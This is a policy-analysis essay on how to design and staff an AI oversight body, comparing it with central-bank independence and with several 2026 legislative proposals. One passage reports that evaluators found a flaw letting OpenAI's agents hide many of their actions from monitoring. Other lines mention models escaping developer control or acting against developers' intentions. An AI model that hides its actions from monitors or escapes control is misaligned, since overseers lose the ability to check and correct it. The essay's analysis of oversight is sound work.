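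Two assumptions matter more than the numbers. The first is that the regulator can see whether the developer took care. If he can't, the developer has no reason to spend money on care, and a regulator with w above 1.25 will assume it took none and refuse everything. Society then gets nothing, which is less than the 2 it would get from a lenient regulator. This makes access to the companies at least as important as the regulator's attitude. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access close to an employee's.

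The argument also requires that the developer cannot add the care later. Otherwise, a regulator with society's own weights could send a careless system back, and would do so whenever the loss from delay was less than 3, because a careful release is worth 3 more than a careless one. The developer would then take care from the start to avoid the delay. OpenAI repaired its test environments in 11 days, which suggests that some safeguards are easy to add. Others, such as choosing the training data carefully, may have to come before training, and the case for a biased regulator is strongest for those.

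### Binding rules and damages as substitutes

A law could forbid release unless the risk is 5 per cent or less. If an official with society's own weights applied this rule and could not waive it, the average would be 3.5, the same as under the best biased regulator. But someone would have to tell a risk of 5 per cent from one of 8, and Anthropic's experience with biological risks suggests that nobody can do this yet. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the tests no longer provide good evidence that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that it is high. Laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

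A rule about conduct is easier to check. Legislators could require particular tests, security measures and outside reviews, and an inspector could verify that the developer had carried them out. Such a rule works as long as legislators know which measures reduce the risk, but it becomes outdated as the technology changes. Rogoff made the same objection to fixed rules for monetary policy, though the changes that mattered in monetary policy took decades.

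Liability avoids the need to measure risk in advance. Suppose the developer must pay damages after an accident. Taking care costs it 3 and lowers its chance of paying by 6 percentage points, so it takes care if damages exceed 50. If damages are between 50 and 75, it also goes ahead with the systems for which care works poorly, and society again gets 3.5 on average. With full damages of 100, it abandons these systems because it would bear all the expected harm but collect only 6 of the 10 in benefits, and society's average falls to 2.5.

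This remedy needs no regulator, so it doesn't depend on one keeping a promise. But it fails if the developer can't pay. A company with assets worth less than 50 has too little to lose, and the worst accidents people fear from AI would cost more than any company owns. Liability therefore suits ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants both an authority that can block training or release and continued liability for companies whose negligence causes damage, even if they have followed the rules.

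The closest formal study of AI safety rules, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), also treats such rules as a way to make commitments, in this case by companies. It models a developer that builds a general system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. The developer spends on safety before the specialist does.

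Suppose the developer and the specialist share the revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in 2, and adding x units costs a company x². With no regulation, each adds half a unit, so the product's safety is 1 and each company earns 0.75. Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety of 0.8, less than the companies were already achieving. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.8 anyway. Safety falls from 1 to 0.8, the developer's profit rises to 0.8, and the specialist's falls to 0.16.

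A stricter law that covers both companies does much better. If the developer has to reach 1 and the specialist 2, safety doubles and each company earns 1. Without the law, each company spends less because half the revenue from its spending goes to the other.

Laufer and colleagues' results are a reason to regulate the developers of general systems as well as the businesses that use them, and to avoid token standards. The results don't help decide how strict a regulator's own preferences should be. In their model, the regulator sets a minimum standard and is never tempted to waive it, and no accident harms anyone outside the two companies.

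### Weighing harm more heavily or thinking it more likely

"Safety-leaning" can mean two things, and people usually don't say which they mean. A harm-averse regulator agrees with everyone else about the risk but cares more about it, while a pessimistic regulator cares about harm exactly as much as the public does but thinks it more likely. In the example, a harm-averse regulator with w = 1.5 weights the expected harm of a careless release up from 8 to 12 and refuses. A pessimist who believes the chance of an accident is 12 per cent, not 8, also gets 12 and refuses.

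The pessimist and the harm-averse regulator should decide differently once better evidence arrives. If long experience with similar systems establishes that the risk is 8 per cent, the pessimist should start approving careless systems. Developers would foresee this and stop taking care. The harm-averse regulator accepts the same evidence but still refuses, because it concerns the size of the risk and not how much he minds it. Only his kind of bias, which Rogoff's central banker shares, can make a lasting promise to refuse careless systems credible.

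People arguing about AI mostly disagree about how likely harm is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares trying to build superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence, to Russian roulette in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted in Scientific American, thinks the big companies have joined a "hype train" about AI that improves itself. Someone could hold either view without having unusual values. A government that appointed a well-known safety advocate would therefore probably get someone who thinks harm is more likely than others do.

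If the pessimist is right, the public gains from following him because he knows more, which is Dessein's reason for delegating, not Rogoff's. If he is wrong, his refusals are mistakes. A legislature can help the public tell which kind of official it has by requiring the regulator to publish his risk estimate separately from his decision. Outside experts could then dispute the estimate, and elected politicians could decide whether they want any caution the estimate doesn't explain. If accidents are rare, though, the evidence that would correct a pessimist may not arrive for many years.

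### Where AI differs from money

Walsh's worry about a banker who chooses his own measure of success applies with more force to releasing powerful AI. A central bank's results appear every month in a price index that it shouldn't control, whereas Anthropic writes its own thresholds and has had trouble wording them. One threshold concerned AI that would "compress two years" of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the speed at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic had to explain that it meant the first. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions between February and July.

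Because accidents are rare, it is also hard to judge a regulator by his record. At a risk of 8 per cent each, ten careless releases have a 43 per cent chance of causing no accident, compared with 82 per cent for ten careful ones. A lax regulator and a good one would look the same after ten releases without an accident. Wage setters, by contrast, can discover within a year or two that a central bank has misled them.

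Some AI harms might also be irreversible, while a regulator who refuses a system today can approve it next year. This is a good argument for caution, but not for appointing a biased official. An official with the same weights as the public would already account for irreversibility, because it increases the harm from an accident (100 in the example) and leaves w at 1.

The costs of refusal are harder to see than the costs of an accident. Everyone would know about an accident and ask who had approved the system, but patients who would have benefited from a medical discovery never find out that a refusal delayed it. An official who fears blame will therefore lean towards refusing even if he started with the public's priorities, and a government that deliberately appoints a cautious person may end up with more caution than it intended. In the example, that could push w past 2. The developer would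 complain loudly about losing its benefit of 6, but the loss of the 4 that would have gone to everyone else would go unnoticed. The cost of an overly strict central banker is easier to see, because unemployment figures come out monthly.

Foreign competition changes the calculation most. Another country's inflation doesn't prevent a central bank from keeping its own prices stable, as long as the exchange rate can move. But refusing to allow an AI system's release may only hand the market to a foreign developer. Suppose that after a refusal there is an even chance that a foreign company releases an equally careless system. If it does, the home public still gets 4 in benefits and faces an expected harm of 8. Refusing is therefore worth 2 − 4w to the regulator instead of zero, and he refuses a careless domestic system only if w is above 2, rather than above 1.25. The regulator who was ideal without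 foreign competition, with a weight of 1.5, now approves everything.

If a foreign release is certain, no weight on harm is large enough to make the regulator refuse. He compares 10 − 8w from approving with 4 − 8w from refusing, and approving is always better because the harm happens either way. A safety-leaning body can therefore make a country's own developers more careful only if refusing a system keeps it, or something like it, away from the public. This is a serious limit, and Amodei has it in mind when he rejects a full pause on the ground that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

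An international body could in principle remove this limit. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) find in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that such bodies usually have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. For example, negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join. A single body also gives lobbyists one place to apply pressure.

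The last difference is who has the expertise. Economists outside a central bank can use public data to check whether its interest rates make sense, but much of what people would need to know about a new AI system is inside the company that built it. Outsiders can find important things if a company lets them in. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, discovered a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

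### Financial stability as a closer comparison

Besides keeping prices stable, central banks work to prevent financial crises, a job that looks more like AI regulation. Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, compared this job with monetary policy in *Central Bank Independence – in need of further thinking*, a speech at Columbia University in April 2026. He sees a similar case for delegating both, because a government that wants a stable financial system may still be tempted to lower standards to encourage lending and growth.

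But he calls the delegation of financial stability a "less robust contract", because no single number can capture the goal and the line between acceptable risk and danger is hard to draw. He said "success in the world of financial stability comes when nothing happens", which leaves the public little to reward.

Bailey also finds that the pressure is more direct in financial regulation than in monetary policy. A change in interest rates affects nearly everyone, while a rule on how much capital banks must hold greatly affects particular companies, which lobby against it. The pressure is strongest when an official tells an individual company to do something against its wishes. An AI regulator would face that situation all the time, with only a few companies to regulate and a great deal of money depending on each decision. Other parts of government also claim a say in financial stability, and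 defence, trade and energy ministries would all have views on AI.

Lobbying also grows as a crisis recedes, just when officials should be using the calm to build up defences. When Bailey quoted the economist Hyman Minsky's warning that people forget past crises, a listener politely suggested that it was time to retire Minsky. Lobbying over AI may follow the same course. In a September 2026 poll reported by AP, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but the poll came only weeks after the summer's incidents. A body founded in such a mood would face the most pressure after two or three quiet years.

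Bailey has a stake in the argument because he heads an institution whose independence he wants to strengthen. His proposed remedy is to tie both jobs to one goal, protecting the value of money. That doesn't transfer to AI either, because AI safety has no similarly familiar idea that could unify a regulator's mandate.

His comparison gives one reason to appoint a biased regulator and one reason not to. Where nobody can measure success, the government can't use Walsh's fine or Svensson's target, so the regulator's own attitude matters more than it does in monetary policy. That is a reason to choose the regulator carefully, as Rogoff would. But the public also can't check whether the regulator's bias is the right size, and a weak contract gives it little power to correct him.

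### Politicians or officials for AI release

The tests that Alesina and Tabellini, Maskin and Tirole, and Tucker propose for dividing work between politicians and officials give a mixed answer.

| Test | How AI release compares | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | Few people can test a frontier model, and voters can't judge how well they do it | Officials |
| Speed of results | An accident may happen long after the release, or never | Officials |
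| Powerful interests | A few rich companies have a lot to gain from each approval | Officials, if the companies can't reward them |
| Politicians' ability to commit | Plausibly weak, but untested | Officials, weakly |
| A goal that the public can check | Nobody has an agreed measure of the risk | Politicians |
| Settled public wishes | A majority wants a slower pace, but people disagree about how much to give up for it | Politicians |
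| Effects on other policies | Release affects defence, trade and jobs | Politicians |
| Winners and losers | Some workers and companies lose, and may need compensation | Politicians |
| Outside experts who can judge the work | A few exist, but they depend on the companies for access | Unclear |

The table combines two different decisions, so counting its rows would be a poor way to decide. One is how much risk the country should accept in exchange for faster progress. That is a question about values, and the answer has large effects on who gains and who loses. Politicians have not settled it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, while President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. An independent body that settled this question alone would fail most of Tucker's conditions.

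Judging whether a particular system meets a standard set by the legislature is a much better task for officials. The task is technical, its results are slow to appear, and one company gains a lot from a favourable answer. New Zealand and the United Kingdom divide monetary policy in a similar way, with the government setting the goal and the central bank choosing the instruments. This division is harder to draw for AI, because the legislature can't write down a goal as precise as 2 per cent inflation. If it asks only for "acceptable" risk, officials will have to decide what that means, which is a political choice. A list of required tests and safeguards, which the legislature updates often, would leave them less room to make that choice.

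Career concerns would also give the regulator's staff a reason not to refuse a system, because few people can test a frontier model and the companies most eager to hire them are the ones they would be regulating. Even a regulator who leaned toward safety when appointed might not stay that way, so a limit on where officials can work after leaving office may matter as much as their initial views.

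## Proposals of 2026 for an AI oversight body, compared with the central bank model

The US government began holding back AI models in 2026, before Congress had passed a law for this. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. The government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations.

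Monetary economists would call this discretion, because officials decided case by case and developers could not know in advance what the officials would accept. Several groups have proposed a more regular process.

One proposal is an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that US stockbrokers have to join and pay for. FINRA writes and enforces their rules, which a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can change or cancel. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Thomas suggested the idea in April and Google adopted it in June. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, argued for it in an essay in July, and days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan.

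Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress, which the law firm Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation published a blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, wants every AI company to hold a federal charter, as national banks do. President Trump chose a voluntary accord with the companies in September, and in October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy.

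| Design | Who chooses the decision makers | Likely lean | What protects them | Who can override them | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, for comparison | Mostly the president and Senate | Against inflation, by an uncertain amount | 14-year terms, dismissal only for cause, own budget | Congress, by changing the law | High employment and stable prices |
| Industry-funded body, Thomas's version | Industry and independent board members together | Towards release where all members share the cost of caution | Terms of more than four years, and only the board can remove its members | A supervising agency, then the courts | Preventing catastrophes |
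| Treasury-backed plan | Undecided in July | Unclear, with banks and AI companies both involved | Undecided in July | The SEC | Safety standards set with industry |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The president, who picks the Commerce Secretary | Towards release | Nothing | A federal judge has to approve any halt | Preventing mass casualties or damage above $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, who picks an Under Secretary | Whatever the president wants | Nothing | Courts, and orders expire after 45 or 90 days | Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk |
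| ARI's blueprint | Left open, possibly the Commerce Department | Towards safety | Standards that may not fall | Courts after 72 hours, Congress after nine years | Minimum standards for five kinds of risk |
| Jayapal's charters | Congress itself decides on the largest companies | Towards refusal | Income from charter fees | Congress | Safety, competition, privacy and workers' rights |
| Accord and Super Intelligence Force | The president | Towards speed | Nothing | The president | An American lead in AI |

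None of the AI proposals sets a harm weight, so the entries in the lean column are judgements, based mainly on who would choose the officials and what happens if they do nothing.

ARI and Jayapal both borrow from bank regulation. ARI wants a standing team of examiners to check developers' safety practices, like the teams the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks. Jayapal's plan combines the rules for national banks with the testing required for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons, according to *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026). Neither proposal includes the feature of central banking that Rogoff wrote about, an independent official whose known bias makes a promise believable.

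### The goals in the proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to setting a goal that an economist could write as a formula. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which only a handful of developers reach. Under the bill, a developer has done enough about catastrophic risk if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Government-licensed verification organisations would apply this test to the very largest developers.

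In the previous section's invented example, a careless release would pass this test because its benefits of 10 exceed its expected harm of 8, so the developer would again have no reason to spend 3 on precautions. The bill in effect requires a regulator that weighs benefits and harms as the public does, as the ally principle recommends, so it does not solve Rogoff's problem.

Instead of appointing someone biased, legislators could fix this by forbidding a release whenever the developer has left out a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. The rule would block the careless release, because a precaution costing 3 would have prevented an expected loss of 6. But officials would still have to estimate how much each precaution helps, and the rule would work only if they could not waive it.

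Other requirements in the bill might have this effect. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety plan and pay for a yearly outside audit. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the plans, so a strict Under Secretary could demand the missing precautions.

Anthropic's draft has a narrower goal. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon killing or badly injuring more than 50 people or causing losses above $1 billion. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Anyone can check such numbers after an accident, but officials would have to forecast them. None of the incidents AI companies have disclosed so far has come close to that scale.

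ARI would have regulators set minimum standards for five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons
- hacking
- AI that automates AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- models that act on their own against their developers' intentions

Congress would write this list into law. Regulators could add to it but not shorten it.

Jayapal's goals are much wider. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that her plan would let a company own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both. The company would also have to recognise unions, put a union representative on its board and stay out of search, social media and retail. Nobody could say in a sentence whether an official had met all these goals, so the plan would fail Tucker's first test for an independent agency.

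Jayapal partly avoids that objection by leaving the biggest choices to elected politicians. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and every company would need reapproval after ten years. Tucker wants elected politicians to make choices about values, but a vote on a single company also gives that company a reason to spend heavily on campaigns. Jayapal's framework does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear which businesses it would cover.

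### What the Slaughter ruling leaves possible

Under *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could fire at will the head of a federal agency that fines AI developers or stops releases. Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one federal agency over another, and that the supervisor's attitude will always depend on which party is in power.

Most of the proposals do not try to make the oversight body independent. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would depend for the job on the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can already dismiss. Anthropic's draft also relies on the Commerce Department. Congress could try giving oversight of AI to the Federal Reserve, the agency the Court spared, but in the Cook case the majority declined to endorse new regulatory powers for the Fed that had little to do with monetary policy.

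A federal regulator's lean towards safety therefore lasts only as long as the president wants it. The regulator still has some influence, because developers have to choose some precautions long before they know who will judge the finished system. Suppose the regulator in the example has a harm weight of 1.5 and refuses careless systems. The developer thinks there is a chance q that the president will have installed a lenient replacement by the time its system is ready. Without precautions, the developer earns 6 if that happens and nothing otherwise, or 6q on average. With precautions, it earns 3 either way, because both regulators approve a careful system. It therefore takes precautions as long as q is below one half.

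This resembles Jensen's result that partial protection removes part of the inflation bias. But the calculation assumes that a refusal is final. If the developer can store the system and apply again after the next dismissal or election, a refusal only delays the developer.

A president can replace an official faster than he can change the rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to publish a proposal and take comments before making a rule, and a lenient successor would have to do the same to weaken it. State attorneys general could also enforce much of the Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), those who opt in could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day when developers break their duties to publish, report and submit to audits. State enforcement is probably the strongest protection in the bill because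 the president can't dismiss a state attorney general, although only the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders.

The proposals also differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, a model stays on the market unless the Commerce Department acts, so a president who wants a release needs only a Commerce Secretary who does nothing. Jayapal would require federal approval before the release of any high-risk system. A president who wanted a release would then need an official willing to sign an approval, and outsiders could ask what evidence supported it. This bias toward caution is part of the procedure, so it would survive an official's dismissal, unlike the bias in Rogoff's model, which depends on who holds the office. However, an understaffed authority would delay safe systems simply by working slowly.

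The number of agencies that can stop a model also matters. If there are several, the most cautious one decides, and a president who wants a release has more officials to persuade or replace. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would bar other federal agencies from restricting models on grounds of catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the California Democrat Ted Lieu plans to promote, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a shutdown power.

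### Courts

Federal judges serve for life, so giving them a role looks like a way around *Slaughter*. Anthropic's draft gives them the largest role, since the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would issue the order directly. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. ARI's emergency orders would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

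In all three designs the judge can only restrain the government, because no emergency case reaches the court unless the Commerce Secretary wants to halt a model. Stopping a model therefore requires both the Secretary and a judge to agree. This protects developers from an overzealous president, but the public has no similar protection if the president is lenient. In the Cook case, by contrast, the courts protected the official herself.

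Judges would also have to apply a legal test to uncertain forecasts, and the two proposals' tests differ more than their wording suggests. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as foreseeable and material, and an imminent one as "present or impending". On a literal reading, an 8 per cent chance of a major accident could count as imminent as soon as the model exists. The emergency power proposed by ARI, the safety group, is narrower because it would require substantial evidence that severe harm itself is present or imminent, a test that an 8 per cent chance would probably fail.

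An emergency order works best when the developer can add the missing safeguard afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary list the conditions for lifting each order, so the order would in effect send a system that lacks safeguards back for repairs. If the fault lies in the training data, the developer might have to train the system again from the start, and a 90-day order would expire long before that was finished.

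### States

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own safety laws for frontier developers. The president has no say over who enforces them, so state law is the simplest way around *Slaughter*.

ARI argues that these laws are a necessary start but don't ensure that the safety plans developers must publish are adequate. States also can't easily test a model for dangerous knowledge about weapons, since some of that work requires security clearances. The greatest threat to state laws is pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on the same subjects.

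Supporters of pre-emption want to avoid what Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, calls "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". She was defending the *Great American AI Act*, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* also quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, who said that state lawmakers had been a backstop while Congress stalled. Under ARI's blueprint, complying with a federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well.

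A strict state would face the same problem as a strict country with foreign competitors. If a company can offer a model from the state next door, blocking it locally prevents little of the risk. A state rule therefore works best when it affects how a company trains and tests a model, because the company will probably not build a separate version for each state.

### A private board under a federal supervisor

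Thomas presents the industry-funded body as the best way to recover some independence. The president could not dismiss its board, because it would belong to a private non-profit. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

Under current constitutional doctrine, however, a private body's rules can take effect only if the government approves them. In Thomas's design, the supervising agency would also approve the body's budget and hear appeals, and it could veto new board members and punish the body for failing to enforce its rules. The president could dismiss the agency's head, so a president who wanted faster releases could leave the board alone and have the agency reject every strict rule the board proposed.

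Thomas would limit this power by requiring the supervisor to give reasons, take public comments and answer to the courts. These limits would make interference slower and more visible, much as New Zealand's law allows the government to override its central bank's target only in public. They would work better against a supervisor who rewrites rules than against one who declines to approve new ones. The existing rules and the staff who check compliance with them would be most of what survives a hostile president.

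Thomas would put the supervisor in the Commerce Department, building on its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already evaluates models. He concedes that the department traditionally promotes industry. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a recent example in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling restricted chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The episode matters because the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would give the same department the power to stop a model.

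The body could also face a challenge under *Slaughter*. If enforcing the law against private companies is executive power, a challenger could argue that a private board enforcing binding rules must be under closer control by the president. FINRA's long history would help the board's case, but the Court overruled a precedent from 1935, so age alone doesn't protect an arrangement.

### International bodies

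A treaty can bind a government more tightly than its own laws. For example, no single member state can change the treaty that protects the European Central Bank. In a 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed an international body for AI called the Geotechnology Stability Board. It would have copied the Financial Stability Board, through which central banks, finance ministries and regulators coordinate. Governments have not set it up. A faithful copy could not have stopped the release of an AI model, because the Financial Stability Board can only make recommendations.

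The main proposals of 2026 start with the United States. Google suggests that countries could eventually test their own companies' models and accept one another's approvals. That would avoid duplicate tests, but each government would be judging companies it wants to succeed and would bear only part of the harm from a mistake. A country with lenient tests might also attract developers from stricter ones. Strict common standards would prevent this, but Cihon and colleagues found that international bodies usually have to give up either strictness or members.

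### Whether an industry-funded body would lean towards release

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare AI companies paying their own evaluators to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Evaluators currently need the company's permission to see each new model and must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so an evaluator who is too critical may not get access to the next one. The paper also warns of "composition drift", in which a board's public representatives acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift.

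Thomas expects some of this, writing that without outside pressure the body's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He would let the supervisor set a deadline for a new rule and write the rule itself if the body fails to. He would also fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer could threaten its budget. Members would also want the body to examine their rivals, because each rule costs some companies more than others.

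The argument from rivalry works only for rules that burden companies unequally, not for burdens they all share, such as a longer wait before release. In the invented example, every developer earns 6 from a release and none pays for the accident, so they would all prefer a lenient rule to a strict one that applied to everyone.

FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry, so a united industry group needs only two public members for a majority. On Thomas's board, independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, so industry would again need only two of their votes. A new independent member would also need the support of most industry members. That would exclude cranks, but also anyone with Rogoff's kind of bias whom the companies expected to reject their models. A similar rule for central banks would let the finance ministry veto any candidate who disliked inflation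 too much.

The comparison with credit ratings fits the FRONTIER Act better than it fits FINRA. Bond issuers could choose a lenient rating agency, and under the Act each of the largest developers would retain its own verification organisation. A single compulsory body such as FINRA removes that choice. The Act would require the government to check that verifiers are independent of the industry, and to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But since accidents are rare, a lax verifier could keep its licence for years.

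ARI's remedies address this more directly. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. Verifiers would rotate, and rules would restrict moves between verifiers and developers. The government would examine every developer itself until enough qualified verifiers existed, and would always do part of the work. In the last of ARI's three stages, each developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another, so a lenient report would stand out.

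Nguyen and colleagues go further and would keep industry money from influencing the standards. Companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment, and would have to commit funding and access together for several years. Someone else would then have to pay for the standards. Thomas prefers industry money because he considers funding from Congress unstable, and he expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each, which Congress won't pay civil servants.

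The Treasury's plan might offset the developers' influence by giving Wall Street, as well as Silicon Valley, a larger part in setting standards. Wall Street firms want protection from AI-assisted hacking. Posen argued that a central bank stays independent only if an influential group wants low inflation, and banks could play a similar role for AI. But banks have a much stronger interest in preventing cyberattacks than biological attacks, and nothing suggests that they would resist a release that threatened only other people.

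An industry-funded body would therefore probably lean towards release when caution costs every member money. It could still be stricter than the current arrangement. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports that the Super Intelligence Force's leaders include a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Force's chair, Jay Clayton, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

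### Whether a safety-leaning body would refuse too much

AI companies and people close to Trump complain that regulators will hold back useful AI. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive American systems. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called this the result of America "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. The complaint has some support in theory, since officials who fear blame for accidents tend to refuse approval too often.

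The June restrictions are poor evidence for it, though. They came from an administration that had no safety-leaning regulator and whose president has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Companies can face heavy restrictions without a permanent regulator, and Thomas and ARI both argue that clear rules would serve developers better than a government that reacts to each new model. The companies' claim that the demands were excessive is also hard to assess, because they had an interest in making it.

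The safety side also replies that the main proposals are limited. ARI's proposal would cover only developers that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, and all of it would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The expiry date limits the damage from a mistaken law, but it also makes the law a weaker commitment, because a government that wants to abandon the rules would have to win a repeal vote in year five but could simply let them expire in year nine.

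Over-restriction is a more serious risk with ARI's standards, because regulators could tighten the margin of safety but never loosen it. This rule would still apply after regulators were dismissed and would stop a lenient regulator from lowering the standards, so it would partly serve the same purpose as Rogoff's biased official. But suppose a cautious regulator sets the limit in the example at a 2 per cent chance of an accident. Developers would then never release the half of all systems for which care works poorly, and the average value to society would be 2.5 instead of the 3.5 possible with a limit of 5 per cent. A later regulator who noticed the mistake could not correct it. ARI would let regulators relax technical requirements as methods improve, but only if the public stayed just as safe.

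Several other proposals would restrict AI much more. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The act would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. AI companies would then have a strong reason to want the agency created quickly, while people who want no advanced AI at all would have a reason to delay it. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed's plan adds a ban on AI systems that design more capable AI systems, along with an independent safety agency. After *Slaughter*, that agency could be independent of the companies, but it would have little independence from the president.

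The strongest argument against a strict US body remains foreign competition. Thomas would address this by barring cloud companies and other businesses from supplying foreign models that don't meet the same rules. The government would keep a list of cleared models that have publicly downloadable weights (the numbers that make a model work).

If this reduced the chance of an equally careless foreign substitute from one half to one fifth, the harm weight needed to refuse a careless American system would fall from 2 to about 1.4. A moderately biased regulator could then make a difference again. Thomas expects the rules to reach most business use, which accounts for most of the volume, but admits they would not stop a determined individual. They would help against accidents at companies that obey the law, but would do much less against someone who wants a model for an attack.

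### After the November elections

The July plan for an industry-funded regulator has not become law. In September the administration announced the accord instead, and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking others, but nothing obliges them to continue. The Super Intelligence Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's role.

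The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could reach a vote in December (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Jayapal's plan was still an outline in late November, and Anthropic's bill was an early private draft when Baker Botts described it that month.

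In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 votes to pass the Senate. Creating a new regulator therefore requires Republican support, and probably Trump's.

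That makes Trahan's latest changes risky for the bill. According to Politico, she is rewriting it to require more incident reports, as well as disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not agreed, and she may go ahead without him. The new version would be stricter but less likely to become law under this president.

Trahan's rewrite would also override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more states in November, so states may act before Congress does. If a state passed a strict safety law in 2027, the rewrite would leave it in place, whereas the July version would override any new duties the state law placed on developers concerning catastrophic risk.
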